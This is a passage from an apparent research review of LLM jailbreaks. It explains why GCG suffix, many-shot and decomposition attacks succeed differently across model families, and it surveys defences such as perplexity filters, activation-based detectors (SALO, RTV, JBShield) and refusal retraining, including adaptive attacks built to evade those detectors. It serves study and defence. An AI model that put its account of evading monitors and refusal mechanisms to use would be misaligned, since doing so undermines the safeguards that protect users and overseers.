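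Decomposition doesn't fit either position. A jailbreak vector is the difference between a forbidden request with an attack and the same request without it. A decomposition attack has no such pair because the attacker never sends the forbidden request. None of Orgad and colleagues' eight jailbreaks was a decomposition attack, and their method would probably do little against one because it is designed not to change ordinary answers. The main exception would be parts of the request that are close to a forbidden subject, since the altered models also refused more harmless questions on sensitive topics such as financial advice.

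## Why one attack acts differently on different model families

GCG suffixes for Qwen 2.5 worked on about seventeen times as many instructions as those for Llama 3.1. MPT resisted fitted suffixes better than three other models but was the most vulnerable to few-shot prompts. A model family combines an architecture, a tokenizer, pretraining data and a way of teaching refusal, any of which could contribute to such gaps, and so could the particular training run that produced each released model.

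### Where refusal can be restored

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, looked for the smallest change inside a jailbroken model that would make it refuse again. Their method, LOCA, takes a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers, then copies small pieces of the model's internal activity from the refused run into the jailbroken one.

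Each piece is the part of a vector that lies along one direction. The directions come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a model's vectors as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions respond to something a person can name, such as requests for code. If $h_j$ is the vector at one token of the jailbreak prompt, $h_o$ is the matching vector from the refused request, and $v$ is a dictionary direction of length one, the patched vector is

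$$\tilde h=h_j-vv^{\top}h_j+vv^{\top}h_o.$$

Suppose a jailbreak moves the toy assistant's diamond-kite question from (5, 4) to (5, 0). A patch along (0, 1) restores (5, 4), and the assistant refuses again. If a different jailbreak moved the question to (0, 4), the patch would have to be along (1, 0).

LOCA uses gradients to estimate which token and direction would bring the model's first output word closest to the refusal. It makes that patch, recalculates, and repeats up to 20 times. The table shows roughly how deep in each model the patches began to restore refusal reliably, given as relative depth (the layer number divided by the number of layers).

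| Model | Layer | Layers in model | Relative depth | Average patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 32 | 22% | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 26 | 38% | 12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36 | 62 | 58% | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22 | 36 | 61% | 10 |

Refusal returned much later in Qwen3 than in Gemma 2, even after allowing for Qwen3's extra layers. But it returned nearly as late in Gemma 3 as in Qwen3, and about 20 percentage points later than in Gemma 2, so the depth at which refusal returns varies within the Gemma family.

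The dictionaries may also explain some of the differences. Llama's was built partly from chat data, while Gemma's were built from general text, so Llama's probably contains more directions that matter for jailbreaks. Kumar and Ahuja also had to use a different mix of jailbreaks for each model, because they could study only those that had worked on it. They counted a refusal as restored when the first output word matched, which is unreliable when both replies begin with "I".

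The location of the patches was more consistent. In both Llama and Gemma 2, early-layer patches fell mostly on the user's message, and by the middle layers they had shifted towards the chat-template tokens. This fits earlier evidence that information about harm moves from the request to the template. Surprisingly, matching the tokens of the two prompts at random worked about as well as matching them carefully. Perhaps most tokens in a refused request carry some general sign of harm, in which case the patches don't restore anything specific to the request.

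### How far a prompt has to move

In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) measured how far a refused prompt has to move towards its jailbreak version before the model answers. They lined up the tokens of the two prompts, filled the gaps with zeros, and blended the two sets of token vectors in gradually changing proportions. Most blends don't correspond to any real text, but a model can still process them.

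They did this for five attacks, including GCG, with 100 pairs of prompts per attack and model. In Qwen3 4B and 14B, many prompts got an answer within the first 5% of the way. In Llama 3.1 8B and in Gemma 3 4B and 12B, this typically happened between 20% and 60% of the way. The two Qwen3 models behaved alike, as did the two Gemma 3 models, so the difference probably isn't due to size.

Chen and colleagues explain jailbreaks through *refusal-escape directions*. These are small changes to the input that push a model towards answering without changing how harmful it takes the request to be. Let $g$ be the gradient of an answer-versus-refusal score with respect to the input, and let $u$ be a direction of length one along which the model's view of the harm changes. In the simplest case, the refusal-escape direction is

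$$r=g-(u^{\top}g)\,u.$$

If $g=(3,4)$ and $u=(1,0)$, then $r=(0,4)$, so an attacker can push the model towards answering by changing only the second coordinate. In an ideal model, $r$ would be zero for every harmful request, because only the harm would affect refusal. Chen and colleagues prove that a model can't always reach this ideal while keeping its intended behaviour on harmless requests. The proof assumes that the two goals require different things of the same layers, and doesn't show how often this happens in real models.

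Chen and colleagues estimate $u$ indirectly. They assume that refusal of the plain request depends only on harm, and use the gradient at that request as $u$. They report that refusal-escape directions account for nearly all of the movement towards answering. For the three attacks that keep the request word for word, this result is nearly guaranteed, because $u$ covers only the request's tokens and the attacks change only the other tokens.

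The contrast between families doesn't depend on that assumption, but it has two other problems. The judge counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, so it would have counted confused replies, which a blended prompt could easily produce. Moving 5% of the way also isn't the same distance in every model, because token vectors differ in size and each model had its own set of successful jailbreaks.

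A newer Qwen model looked unusually robust in a different test. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Deng and colleagues (2027) strengthened dictionary directions one at a time and measured the effect on an internal refusal score, averaged over 5,000 harmful requests. Most directions changed the score by well under 1%. The most effective ones lowered it by up to about 30% in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, but by only about 2% in Qwen3.5 9B. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different tests and different generations of Qwen, but they are a reason to distrust general statements about the safety of the Qwen family.

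The directions that weakened refusal also responded to different kinds of text in each model. Of the 100 most effective directions per model, 96 in Ministral responded mainly to code and 86 in Qwen3.5 responded mainly to web text, while Llama's were more mixed. These differences may reflect what each developer trained on, but they had little practical effect. When Peng and colleagues turned directions into written scenarios and added them to existing attacks, the attacks succeeded 72.6% of the time with scenarios from refusal-weakening directions and 69.4% of the time with scenarios from directions that barely affected refusal.

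### Thirty attacks on ten models

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 published attacks on ten models, using the same requests and the same judge throughout. It excluded attacks that need access to a model's weights, such as GCG. The table shows three of the models, all from OpenAI.

| Model | Average success | Least successful attack | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
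| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% |

Models from one developer can differ widely. An average across attacks can also hide a serious weakness. GPT-OSS-120B blocked 15 of the attacks completely but failed against another 82% of the time. An attack that never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 100% of the time on Qwen3 14B.

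Fang and colleagues also found that the best type of attack depended on the model. On GPT-4, attacks that revise a prompt in response to the model's replies averaged 71.5%, while attacks that try many variants averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with the first type averaging 26.8% and the second 50.9%. But each type contains only five or six attacks, and the second includes two versions of the same attack that scored 90% and 94% on GPT-5.1. Without those two, the second type's average would fall to about 24% and the reversal would disappear.

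Each attack used the settings from its original paper, and most of those settings came from tests on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Some other models may therefore look robust only because nobody adapted the attacks to them.

Settings can matter more than the choice of model. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested two attacks, one that automatically rewrites a request and one that encodes it, on 100 harmful requests under many combinations of settings.

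| Attack and model | Best setting | Average of all settings | At least one setting works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Rewriting, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Encoding, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Encoding, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Encoding, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

They summarise this variation as the gap between the best and average settings, divided by the best. For the encoding attack on Mistral, that is $(81-15.9)/81$, or about 0.80. Some settings of this attack never worked on Mistral, so two research groups could test the same attack on the same model and report 0% and 81%.

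The encoding attack succeeded least often against Llama in every column, so Llama's advantage doesn't depend on one setting. Qwen was more vulnerable than Mistral to rewriting but less vulnerable to encoding, again in every column. This difference seems to come from the models rather than the settings, although the two models also differ greatly in size.

### Templates, safety training and size

The chat template could explain some of the differences between families, because refusal depends heavily on the template tokens and each family has its own. *Bag of Tricks* (2024), cited in Maple and colleagues' study of attack settings, found that the template affects attack success. We can't tell from this how much of the gap between families comes from their templates. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of the same base model with different families' templates and then attack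 each copy.

The tokenizer probably matters most for transferred suffixes. A GCG search chooses a particular sequence of tokens, and another family's tokenizer may split the same characters differently. A suffix could then fail on a new model for reasons unrelated to safety. None of the studies discussed here changes the tokenizer alone.

The evidence that safety training affects an attack's success is stronger, because the same suffix attack worked far more often on Vicuna than on Llama 2, although the two share a base model. But their later training differed in method, data and purpose, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered. Developers can also train a model against a specific attack, as Meta reported doing for many-shot prompts in Llama 3.1. This could make a model family unusually resistant to that attack without making it safer in general.

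Model size is a weaker explanation, because success rates for that attack ranged from 11% to 94% among models of about 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also found that two sizes of model from the same family behaved similarly.

### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

Developers often train one model on another's answers, a process called *distillation*. Zou and colleagues suggested that this might be why their suffixes transferred better to GPT models than to Claude 2, since they had searched for the suffixes partly on Vicuna, which was trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

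*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested whether jailbreaks transfer better between similar models, using 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 10,329 prompts ten times each. The prompts combined 33 kinds of jailbreak with 313 harmful requests. A StrongREJECT judge scored each answer from 0 to 1. A jailbreak's *strength* on a model is its average score over the ten answers, and its *success* is its highest score.

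They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts, so that the result wouldn't simply reflect refusal. For each model, they recorded the vector at the last token before the reply, four-fifths of the way through the layers. They then listed the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt, meaning the other prompts with the closest vectors. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of all such neighbour pairs in two models, their similarity is

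$$m=\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}.$$

Suppose each list contains a question's two nearest neighbours. For the question about string, one model's list has the questions about wood and knots, and another's has the questions about wood and wind. The lists share one of three distinct questions, so the similarity for the string question is 1/3. The measure depends only on which prompts are neighbours, so it works even when the two models' vectors have different lengths.

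Angell and colleagues then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The prediction was always good among very similar models, but only sometimes good among dissimilar ones. High similarity therefore seems to be enough for jailbreaks to transfer, but they can also transfer without it.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter Llama models from successive releases.

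A correlation like this could have other causes. For example, models from the same developer may have both similar vectors and similar safety training. To test for a causal effect, Angell and colleagues made models more alike through distillation. They trained three student models, each on answers from a teacher in another family:

- Qwen2.5 7B learned from Llama 3.1 8B.
- Llama 3.2 3B learned from Qwen2.5 7B.
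- Qwen2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B.

The teachers answered 52,000 harmless instructions and no harmful ones. The training data also included the students' own refusals of harmful requests, so that the students would keep their safety training.

Similarity rose in all three pairs. The largest increase, from 0.28 to 0.42, means the two models shared about 59 of 100 neighbours on average, up from about 44. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, both for the fixed set of prompts and for new GCG suffixes fitted to the students.

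The teachers never changed, so the rise in transfer must have come from the change in the students. Whether greater similarity caused it is less certain. Distillation also changes which jailbreaks are strong on a student, and the measure of transfer counted only those. If the training made a student harder to break, the remaining strong jailbreaks might be ones that work on most models. A student trained on an unrelated third model would have been a useful control. Transfer also didn't closely track similarity, a mismatch that Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer.

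Even so, this is the best causal evidence that a model's weaknesses depend on more than its safety training, because the students learned nothing from their teachers about which requests to refuse. It also suggests that two families could share weaknesses if both learned from the same third model. Distillation within a family hardly changed how similar the models were, possibly because developers already use the same data for several sizes or train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

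### Training on the same data twice

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model would have the same weaknesses if its developer trained it again from scratch. Most comparisons can't show this, because developers usually release only one pretraining run of each model.

Chang and colleagues started with 75 public base models, each with 1 billion parameters. These came from 25 *data recipes*, which are collections of training text with different sources, filters and mixtures. Each recipe had three pretraining runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text. The researchers gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models with the same architecture.

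Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. The share of answers to each prompt that were not refusals forms the model's *vulnerability profile*. If two models are vulnerable to the same prompts, their profiles have a high correlation. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate for each prompt, which makes the raw correlation $r_{ab}$ between models $a$ and $b$ too low, so the researchers corrected it:

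$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}}.$$

Here $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how reliable each profile is, based on how well one half of a model's answers agrees with the other half.

| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | A prompt that nearly always works on one also does on the other | Best template stays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
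| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | not reported |

The last column compares 91 *attack templates*, which are fixed texts that an attacker can wrap around any request. A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The correlations ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes. In smaller models, with 150 and 300 million parameters, a new pretraining run had a slightly larger effect.

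Some prompts work on nearly every model and some on almost none, which makes any two profiles look alike. To remove this effect on one set of prompts, Chang and colleagues estimated how strong each template was and how readily the model refused each request, then subtracted both. The gap in similarity between models from the same run and models from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Using the profiles, the researchers matched all 75 pairs of models from the same run and identified the data recipe correctly for 24 of 50 models.

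Even repeating the seed didn't reproduce the same weaknesses. The researchers pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and the same order of text. The three resulting models had an average correlation of 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds on that recipe. Tiny differences in the hardware's calculations can apparently grow during training until the models have noticeably different weaknesses.

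The judge missed many refusals, so it put the average rate of non-refusal at 52.8%, while a check against human labels suggested 27.8%. Human labels on four models still showed that models from the same run were more alike, with a difference in correlation of 0.156 (95% confidence interval 0.036 to 0.294).

Data mattered more for how often a model failed than for which prompts it failed on. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse on average, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. A new pretraining run can also have a modest practical effect. On the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model, a model from another run with the same data failed to refuse only about 7% less often.

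The models behind the 0.984 figure differed only in the order of the same safety examples, so the figure doesn't show that safety training hardly matters. Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment on one recipe with different safety data and again found that models from the same run were more alike, by 0.178 compared with 0.175 before. But they don't report how much the new safety data changed any one model's profile, which a comparison of safety training would need.

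### Refusal directions in different runs

In an appendix, Chang and colleagues compared refusal directions in 12 models built from three pretraining runs that used the same recipe. The average cosine similarity was 0.947 between models from the same run but −0.021 between models from different runs, which means those directions were almost at right angles. Models from different runs might refuse through different internal mechanisms, or they might share a mechanism that different prompts activate.

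The mechanisms could still be the same, because each run starts with different random weights and can represent the same thing along different coordinates. The researchers therefore computed a rotation that aligned one run's vectors with another's on a separate set of instructions. They used it to map the refusal direction from the first model to the second, then removed the mapped direction from the second model.

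Removing the borrowed direction had almost no effect without the rotation. With the rotation, removing it increased answers to harmful requests by an average of 90% as much as removing the model's own direction did. With a rotation based on mismatched prompts, the figure was only 4%. The runs therefore seem to represent refusal similarly, but in different coordinates.

Chang and colleagues don't claim that the borrowed direction and the model's own direction are the same. About half of the data used for the rotation came from template tokens that are identical in every prompt, and some borrowed directions worked well even though they lined up poorly with the model's own.

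When two runs treated a prompt differently, the one with the stronger refusal signal usually refused more often. The correlation between the difference in signal and the difference in refusal rate was 0.362 at a layer and position chosen in advance. At the last token in a later layer, it was 0.575 across 72 pairs of models from other recipes. So the runs probably differ at least partly in which prompts activate refusal.

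The best position for finding the refusal direction also varied, from the first to the last of the chat template's seven tokens, even though all 12 models used the same template. If researchers had seen such a difference between a Llama model and a Qwen model, they might have attributed it to model family.

### Separating the family from the run

Suppose one Llama model and one Qwen model differ in attack success by $d$. This difference has three parts:

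$$d=(f_{\text{Llama}}-f_{\text{Qwen}})+(u_{\text{Llama}}-u_{\text{Qwen}})+e.$$

Here $f$ is the part that every run of that family's recipe would share, $u$ is the random variation in the particular run, and $e$ is measurement error. With only one model from each family, we cannot separate $f$ from $u$.

Chang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much difference luck can make. When they used a single model's average vulnerability to estimate that of its data recipe, the standard error was 3.44 percentage points. Two models from equally vulnerable recipes would therefore typically differ by about $\sqrt2\times3.44$, or 4.9 points. If larger models vary by a similar amount, luck could explain a gap of five or even ten points, but not one between 11% and 94%.

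Claims about which attack works best on which model are less reliable. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in 25.3% of comparisons with another run on the same data, but in only 2.2% of comparisons within the same run. One attack could therefore beat another on Llama and lose to it on Qwen even if there is no real difference between the families.

These numbers may not apply to current commercial models or to the three attacks compared here. Chang and colleagues' largest models had only 1 billion parameters, and every model got the same prompts. A gradient search, by contrast, adapts its suffix to the model it attacks, so models from two runs might need different suffixes but be equally easy to break. The study didn't test this or examine many-shot or decomposition attacks separately. The 25 data recipes are also probably more alike than two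 companies' training data, so the effect of data could be larger than the study measured.

A controlled experiment would need several pretraining runs for each family, perhaps three with a Llama recipe and three with a Qwen recipe. The researchers would make two versions of each base model, one with each family's safety training. On every version, they would run a new gradient search with the same computing budget, use the same many-shot dialogues, and ask the same decomposed questions with the same helper model. They would test each attack at a range of settings and use one judge for all the results.

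If runs of the same recipe differed about as much as runs of different recipes, the experiment would give no reason to attribute the difference to the model family. If the two groups clearly differed, comparing the two kinds of safety training on the same base models would show how much of the gap came from that training and how much from pretraining.

This would take a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each 7-billion-parameter run took about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics chip, so six runs would take about 90,000 hours before any safety training or attacks. A first step that needs less compute would be to run gradient searches on the models they have already released, which would at least show how much GCG's success varies between runs of the same recipe.

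## Defences that watch the model or surround it

Refusal training can fail in ways that are hard to predict, so companies that host a model usually add other safeguards. These range from filters that flag odd text in the prompt to classifiers that check the finished reply. Each can catch only attacks that show the signs it was built to detect.

### Perplexity filters

Adversarial suffixes usually look like noise, so the simplest defence is to reject improbable text. A language model can measure how improbable a prompt is from the probabilities it gives the tokens. The *perplexity* of a prompt $x$ with $n$ tokens is

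$$\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})\Big).$$

If every token has a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10, however long the prompt is. The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose the toy assistant receives a five-token question about kites, in which each token has a probability of 1 in 10, followed by a five-token suffix, in which each has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The suffix raises the perplexity from 10 to about 316. If the same suffix follows a 95-token message whose tokens also have a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is only about 14, because the suffix makes up just 5% of the tokens being averaged. A *windowed* filter scores short stretches separately, so a stretch that contains only the suffix still has a perplexity of 10,000.

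Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both filters against GCG on five small open models. They set the threshold just high enough to let through every harmful request that had no suffix. At most 1% of the requests with a suffix got through. The basic filter also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed one about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to reject outright, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other checks.

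When they also made the search favour fluent suffixes, the attack soon became no better than asking directly. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because later attacks produce readable text in other ways. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested a perplexity filter on newer Qwen, Mistral and Llama models. The filter caught every GCG prompt, but it caught only 67.2% of the readable AutoDAN prompts on Llama and none on Mistral.

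A many-shot prompt should pass such a filter easily, because its dialogues are ordinary prose and their repeated format probably makes each one more predictable than the last. The parts of a decomposed task should pass too, because they are ordinary questions. Perplexity measures how unusual a text is, not how harmful it is. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the filter caught at most 1.5% of harmful requests sent without any attack. Like the damping of dominant attention links described earlier, the filter defends against suffixes, not against jailbreaks in general.

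### Detectors that read internal activity

A detector that monitors the model's activity might also catch readable attacks. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) tested this on eight models in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*. Six were base and instruction-trained versions of GPT-J, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The other two were a Llama 3.1 model with its refusals removed and Mamba, which has no attention and carries information forward in a running state.

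For each layer, the researchers stacked the vectors from many prompts into a three-dimensional block of numbers. They then approximated the entry for prompt $n$, token position $t$ and coordinate $d$ as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

$$X_{ntd}\approx\sum_{r=1}^{20}a_r(n)\,b_r(t)\,c_r(d).$$

Here $a_r(n)$ measures how strongly pattern $r$ appears in prompt $n$. Each prompt becomes 20 numbers, which a small classifier uses to predict whether the prompt is a jailbreak.

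The classifiers separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in all eight models, often from the early layers onward. The method therefore works on very different architectures, but the researchers had to fit a new detector for each model.

It is less clear what these classifiers detect. The jailbreaks mostly used personas, role-play and orders to ignore the rules, so a classifier could do well by recognising that style. It might then flag a harmless prompt that asks the model to play a pirate. Detection also worked in base models, where the signal can't come from disrupted refusal training because they have none. Kadali and Papalexakis did not test GCG or other optimised attacks.

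They also used the classifiers to stop attacks by skipping any layer where the estimated probability of a jailbreak was above 70%. On the Llama model without refusals, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts. But they counted an attack as stopped even if the reply was incoherent, so skipping layers may often have broken the answer without making the model refuse. The test jailbreaks also came from the same collection as those in the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works on new kinds of attack.

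### Refusal trajectories

Hu and colleagues looked for a signal that a suffix can't erase. In the toy version of their experiment, the assistant is given a question about making a kite and another about making a cake. The experimenter copies activity from the kite question into the cake question, at one token position and three neighbouring layers at a time, and checks whether the assistant now refuses to explain how to make a cake.

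Across 40 pairs of real questions, copying worked best at the harmful word and, in the middle layers, at the tokens just after it. The effect then faded over the following tokens and partly returned at the last one. Hu and colleagues call this pattern the *refusal trajectory*. Most of it comes before any suffix, so a suffix can't change that part.

Their detector, SALO, is a small neural network that scans several layers at every token position and keeps the strongest response to each pattern it has learned. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts after filtering out known jailbreaks, and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of a set of harmless questions chosen to sound harmful. The table shows the share of attacks that SALO and two other detectors caught. The linear probe is a simple classifier like those described earlier.

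| Detector and attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, GCG | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter, AutoDAN | 32.8% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Linear probe, GCG | 82.9% | 71.0% | 64.2% |
| Linear probe, AutoDAN | 99.2% | 32.0% | 98.8% |
| SALO, GCG | 88.3% | 96.5% | 85.4% |
| SALO, AutoDAN | 98.8% | 98.8% | 100% |

SALO was the only one of the three to do well on both attacks in every family. Averaging over positions instead of keeping the strongest responses cut its detection of AutoDAN on Llama from 100% to zero, presumably because the signal occupies only a few positions. SALO reads raw activations, so each model needs its own trained copy, and only someone with access to the model's internals can run it.

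GCG suffixes still reduced detection. On Llama, SALO caught 98.3% of plain harmful requests but 85.4% of those with a suffix, even though the vectors at the request were identical. SALO also processes the suffix's tokens, and some activity there may count as evidence that the prompt is harmless.

Many-shot prompts could still change this signal, because their dialogues come before the request. Hu and colleagues didn't test such prompts, and they left out training prompts longer than 400 tokens. A decomposition attack contains no forbidden request that could produce a trajectory. Like Latent Guard, SALO depends on the model recognising harm, so Hu and colleagues warn that it may miss encoded requests that the model doesn't understand.

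### Training without the refusal direction

Detectors leave the model's refusals as they are. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, tried to make refusal itself harder to suppress. Their method, DeepRefusal, removes the refusal direction $\hat r$ at random places in the model during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. If $h_{l,t}$ is the vector in layer $l$ at token $t$, training replaces it with

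$$h'_{l,t}=h_{l,t}-Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat r\hat r^{\top}h_{l,t}.$$

$Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each randomly 1 or 0 with equal probability. The direction disappears only where both are 1, about a quarter of the time, so the model can't rely on the refusal signal in any one place. HARC instead strengthens the harmfulness and refusal signals directly.

Some training examples also began with part of a harmful answer and then refused, as in Qi and colleagues' method. To separate the effect of these examples from that of removing the direction, Xie and colleagues trained control models on the same data but left the direction in place. The table shows how often GCG succeeded.

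| Model | Original | Control | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 50% | 2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 34% | 20% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 40% | 8% |
| Gemma 7B | 46% | 2% | 0% |

Removing the direction helped a great deal on the Llama and Mistral models. On Gemma, nearly all of the improvement came from the ordinary training data. The control made Llama 3 more vulnerable, so extra refusal training doesn't always help against suffix attacks.

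The benefit varied more between models for other attacks. An attack that disguises requests as programming tasks almost never succeeded on the retrained Llama and Gemma models, but still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from the retrained models, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 36.9% of the time, while Llama 3 almost never did.

Retraining also raised Llama 3's refusal rate on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones to 28.5%, compared with 20.0% for the control. The rate rose to 49.5% when training removed the direction everywhere instead of at random. Conversation quality scores fell by 0.4 to 1.0 points on all four models, though the control models' scores fell about as much.

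Xie and colleagues did not test many-shot or decomposition attacks. The training might help against many-shot prompts if those prompts work by weakening the refusal signal. It gives the model no reason to refuse a harmless question that forms part of a decomposition attack, such as one about bendy wood.

### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows how any of these defences works can design an attack to evade it, so good results against existing attacks don't show how well a defence would hold up once attackers adapt. Hu and colleagues tested one attack aimed at SALO. The detector still caught 84.3% of the prompts, and only 7% of the attacks succeeded, partly because prompts that escaped detection had often lost their original meaning.

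JBShield, which flags a prompt only when it finds signs of both harmful content and a jailbreak, did much worse. Its developers had reported that modified GCG attacks never succeeded against it on Llama 3 8B, but *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) showed that an attack designed with knowledge of the detector succeeded nearly half the time on that model.

Derya and Sunar noticed that the prompts from this attack resembled neither harmless requests nor ordinary harmful ones. Their proposed repair, *Representation Trajectory Verification* (RTV), flags prompts that fall outside both groups. It measures how closely the model's activity lines up with the refusal direction in three layers and at the last five tokens, which gives a list $f$ of 15 numbers. If a group of ordinary prompts has average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how its 15 numbers vary together, then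 the distance from $f$ to that group is

$$d(f)=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}.$$

RTV computes this *Mahalanobis distance* from the prompt to the harmless group and to the harmful group, and flags the prompt if even the smaller distance is too large. With a single number instead of 15, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the group's average. In the toy assistant, projections onto the refusal direction averaged 1.4 for allowed questions and 6.4 for forbidden ones. Suppose both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. If a jailbreak moves the diamond-kite question to 3.0, the question is 3.2 deviations from the allowed group's average and 6.8 from the forbidden group's, so it looks suspicious.

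At a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield. At a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught 81% of them. When Derya and Sunar designed attacks against RTV, the best one succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many search steps. They argue that such an attack has conflicting goals because it must suppress refusal while keeping the refusal signal normal everywhere RTV checks.

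RTV was worse than JBShield on some standard attacks. It caught 88% of ordinary GCG prompts, compared with JBShield's 98%. RTV also caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR, which writes fluent text. Unlike JBShield, which needs examples of each kind of attack, RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks. Derya and Sunar tested RTV only on Llama 3 8B, and its layers and thresholds would need refitting for another model.

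RTV could also miss attacks because it accepts prompts that look like ordinary harmful requests, on the assumption that the model will refuse them. An attack that left the refusal signal in the prompt at its usual strength, but got the model to answer anyway, would pass. The questions in a decomposition attack would also pass, because they look like ordinary harmless ones.

### Classifiers around the model

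A company that hosts a model can also use separate classifiers to check the prompt, the model's reasoning, and the reply before the user sees it. Monitoring accounts and related requests, as discussed earlier for decomposition attacks, can provide evidence that no single exchange contains.

An output classifier checks the model's reply, so it can catch suffix and many-shot attacks without recognising either. The two may get past refusal in different ways, but both are useful to an attacker only if the model writes something harmful. Because the classifier works on text rather than activations, it can also be used with any model family without refitting. It does nothing against decomposition, where each reply is harmless, and it may miss harmful passages in very long text, as the guardrail models described earlier did.

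Several layers of defence can be much stronger than one, but only if they don't all fail together. Suppose an input classifier, the model's own refusals and an output classifier each miss one harmful request in ten. One request in 1,000 gets through if their failures are independent, but one in ten does if the same disguise defeats all three. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, recommend combining checks on prompts, reasoning and replies, using both text and the model's internal activity, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

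### Comparing four deployed systems

Timm and colleagues work with FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. In July 2026 they tested the safeguards of four leading commercial systems against requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They built 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random, and an expert chose another 500 combinations. They called a jailbreak *universal* if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subject areas.

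The last column gives the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search. The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and the other two come from Timm and colleagues' report.

| System | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 chosen | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
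| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The zeros don't prove that no universal jailbreak exists. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so at that rate about 300,000 would work. The $14,000 is a lower bound for this search method, and a different method could cost less.

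The counts for Grok and Gemini may be too low. A reply counted as a jailbreak only if three automated scores all showed success, and this requirement excluded 23.6% of the replies that people had labelled as real jailbreaks, including 33% of those for biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, because the expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for an earlier model, Grok 4.3.

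The comparison also doesn't cover any of the three attack families discussed here. Timm and colleagues left out GCG and other methods that search against a live target, because of their cost. Some of the test prompts included a few invented dialogues, but not the hundreds in a many-shot attack, and none of the tests split a task into harmless-looking parts.

### What a system's score can show

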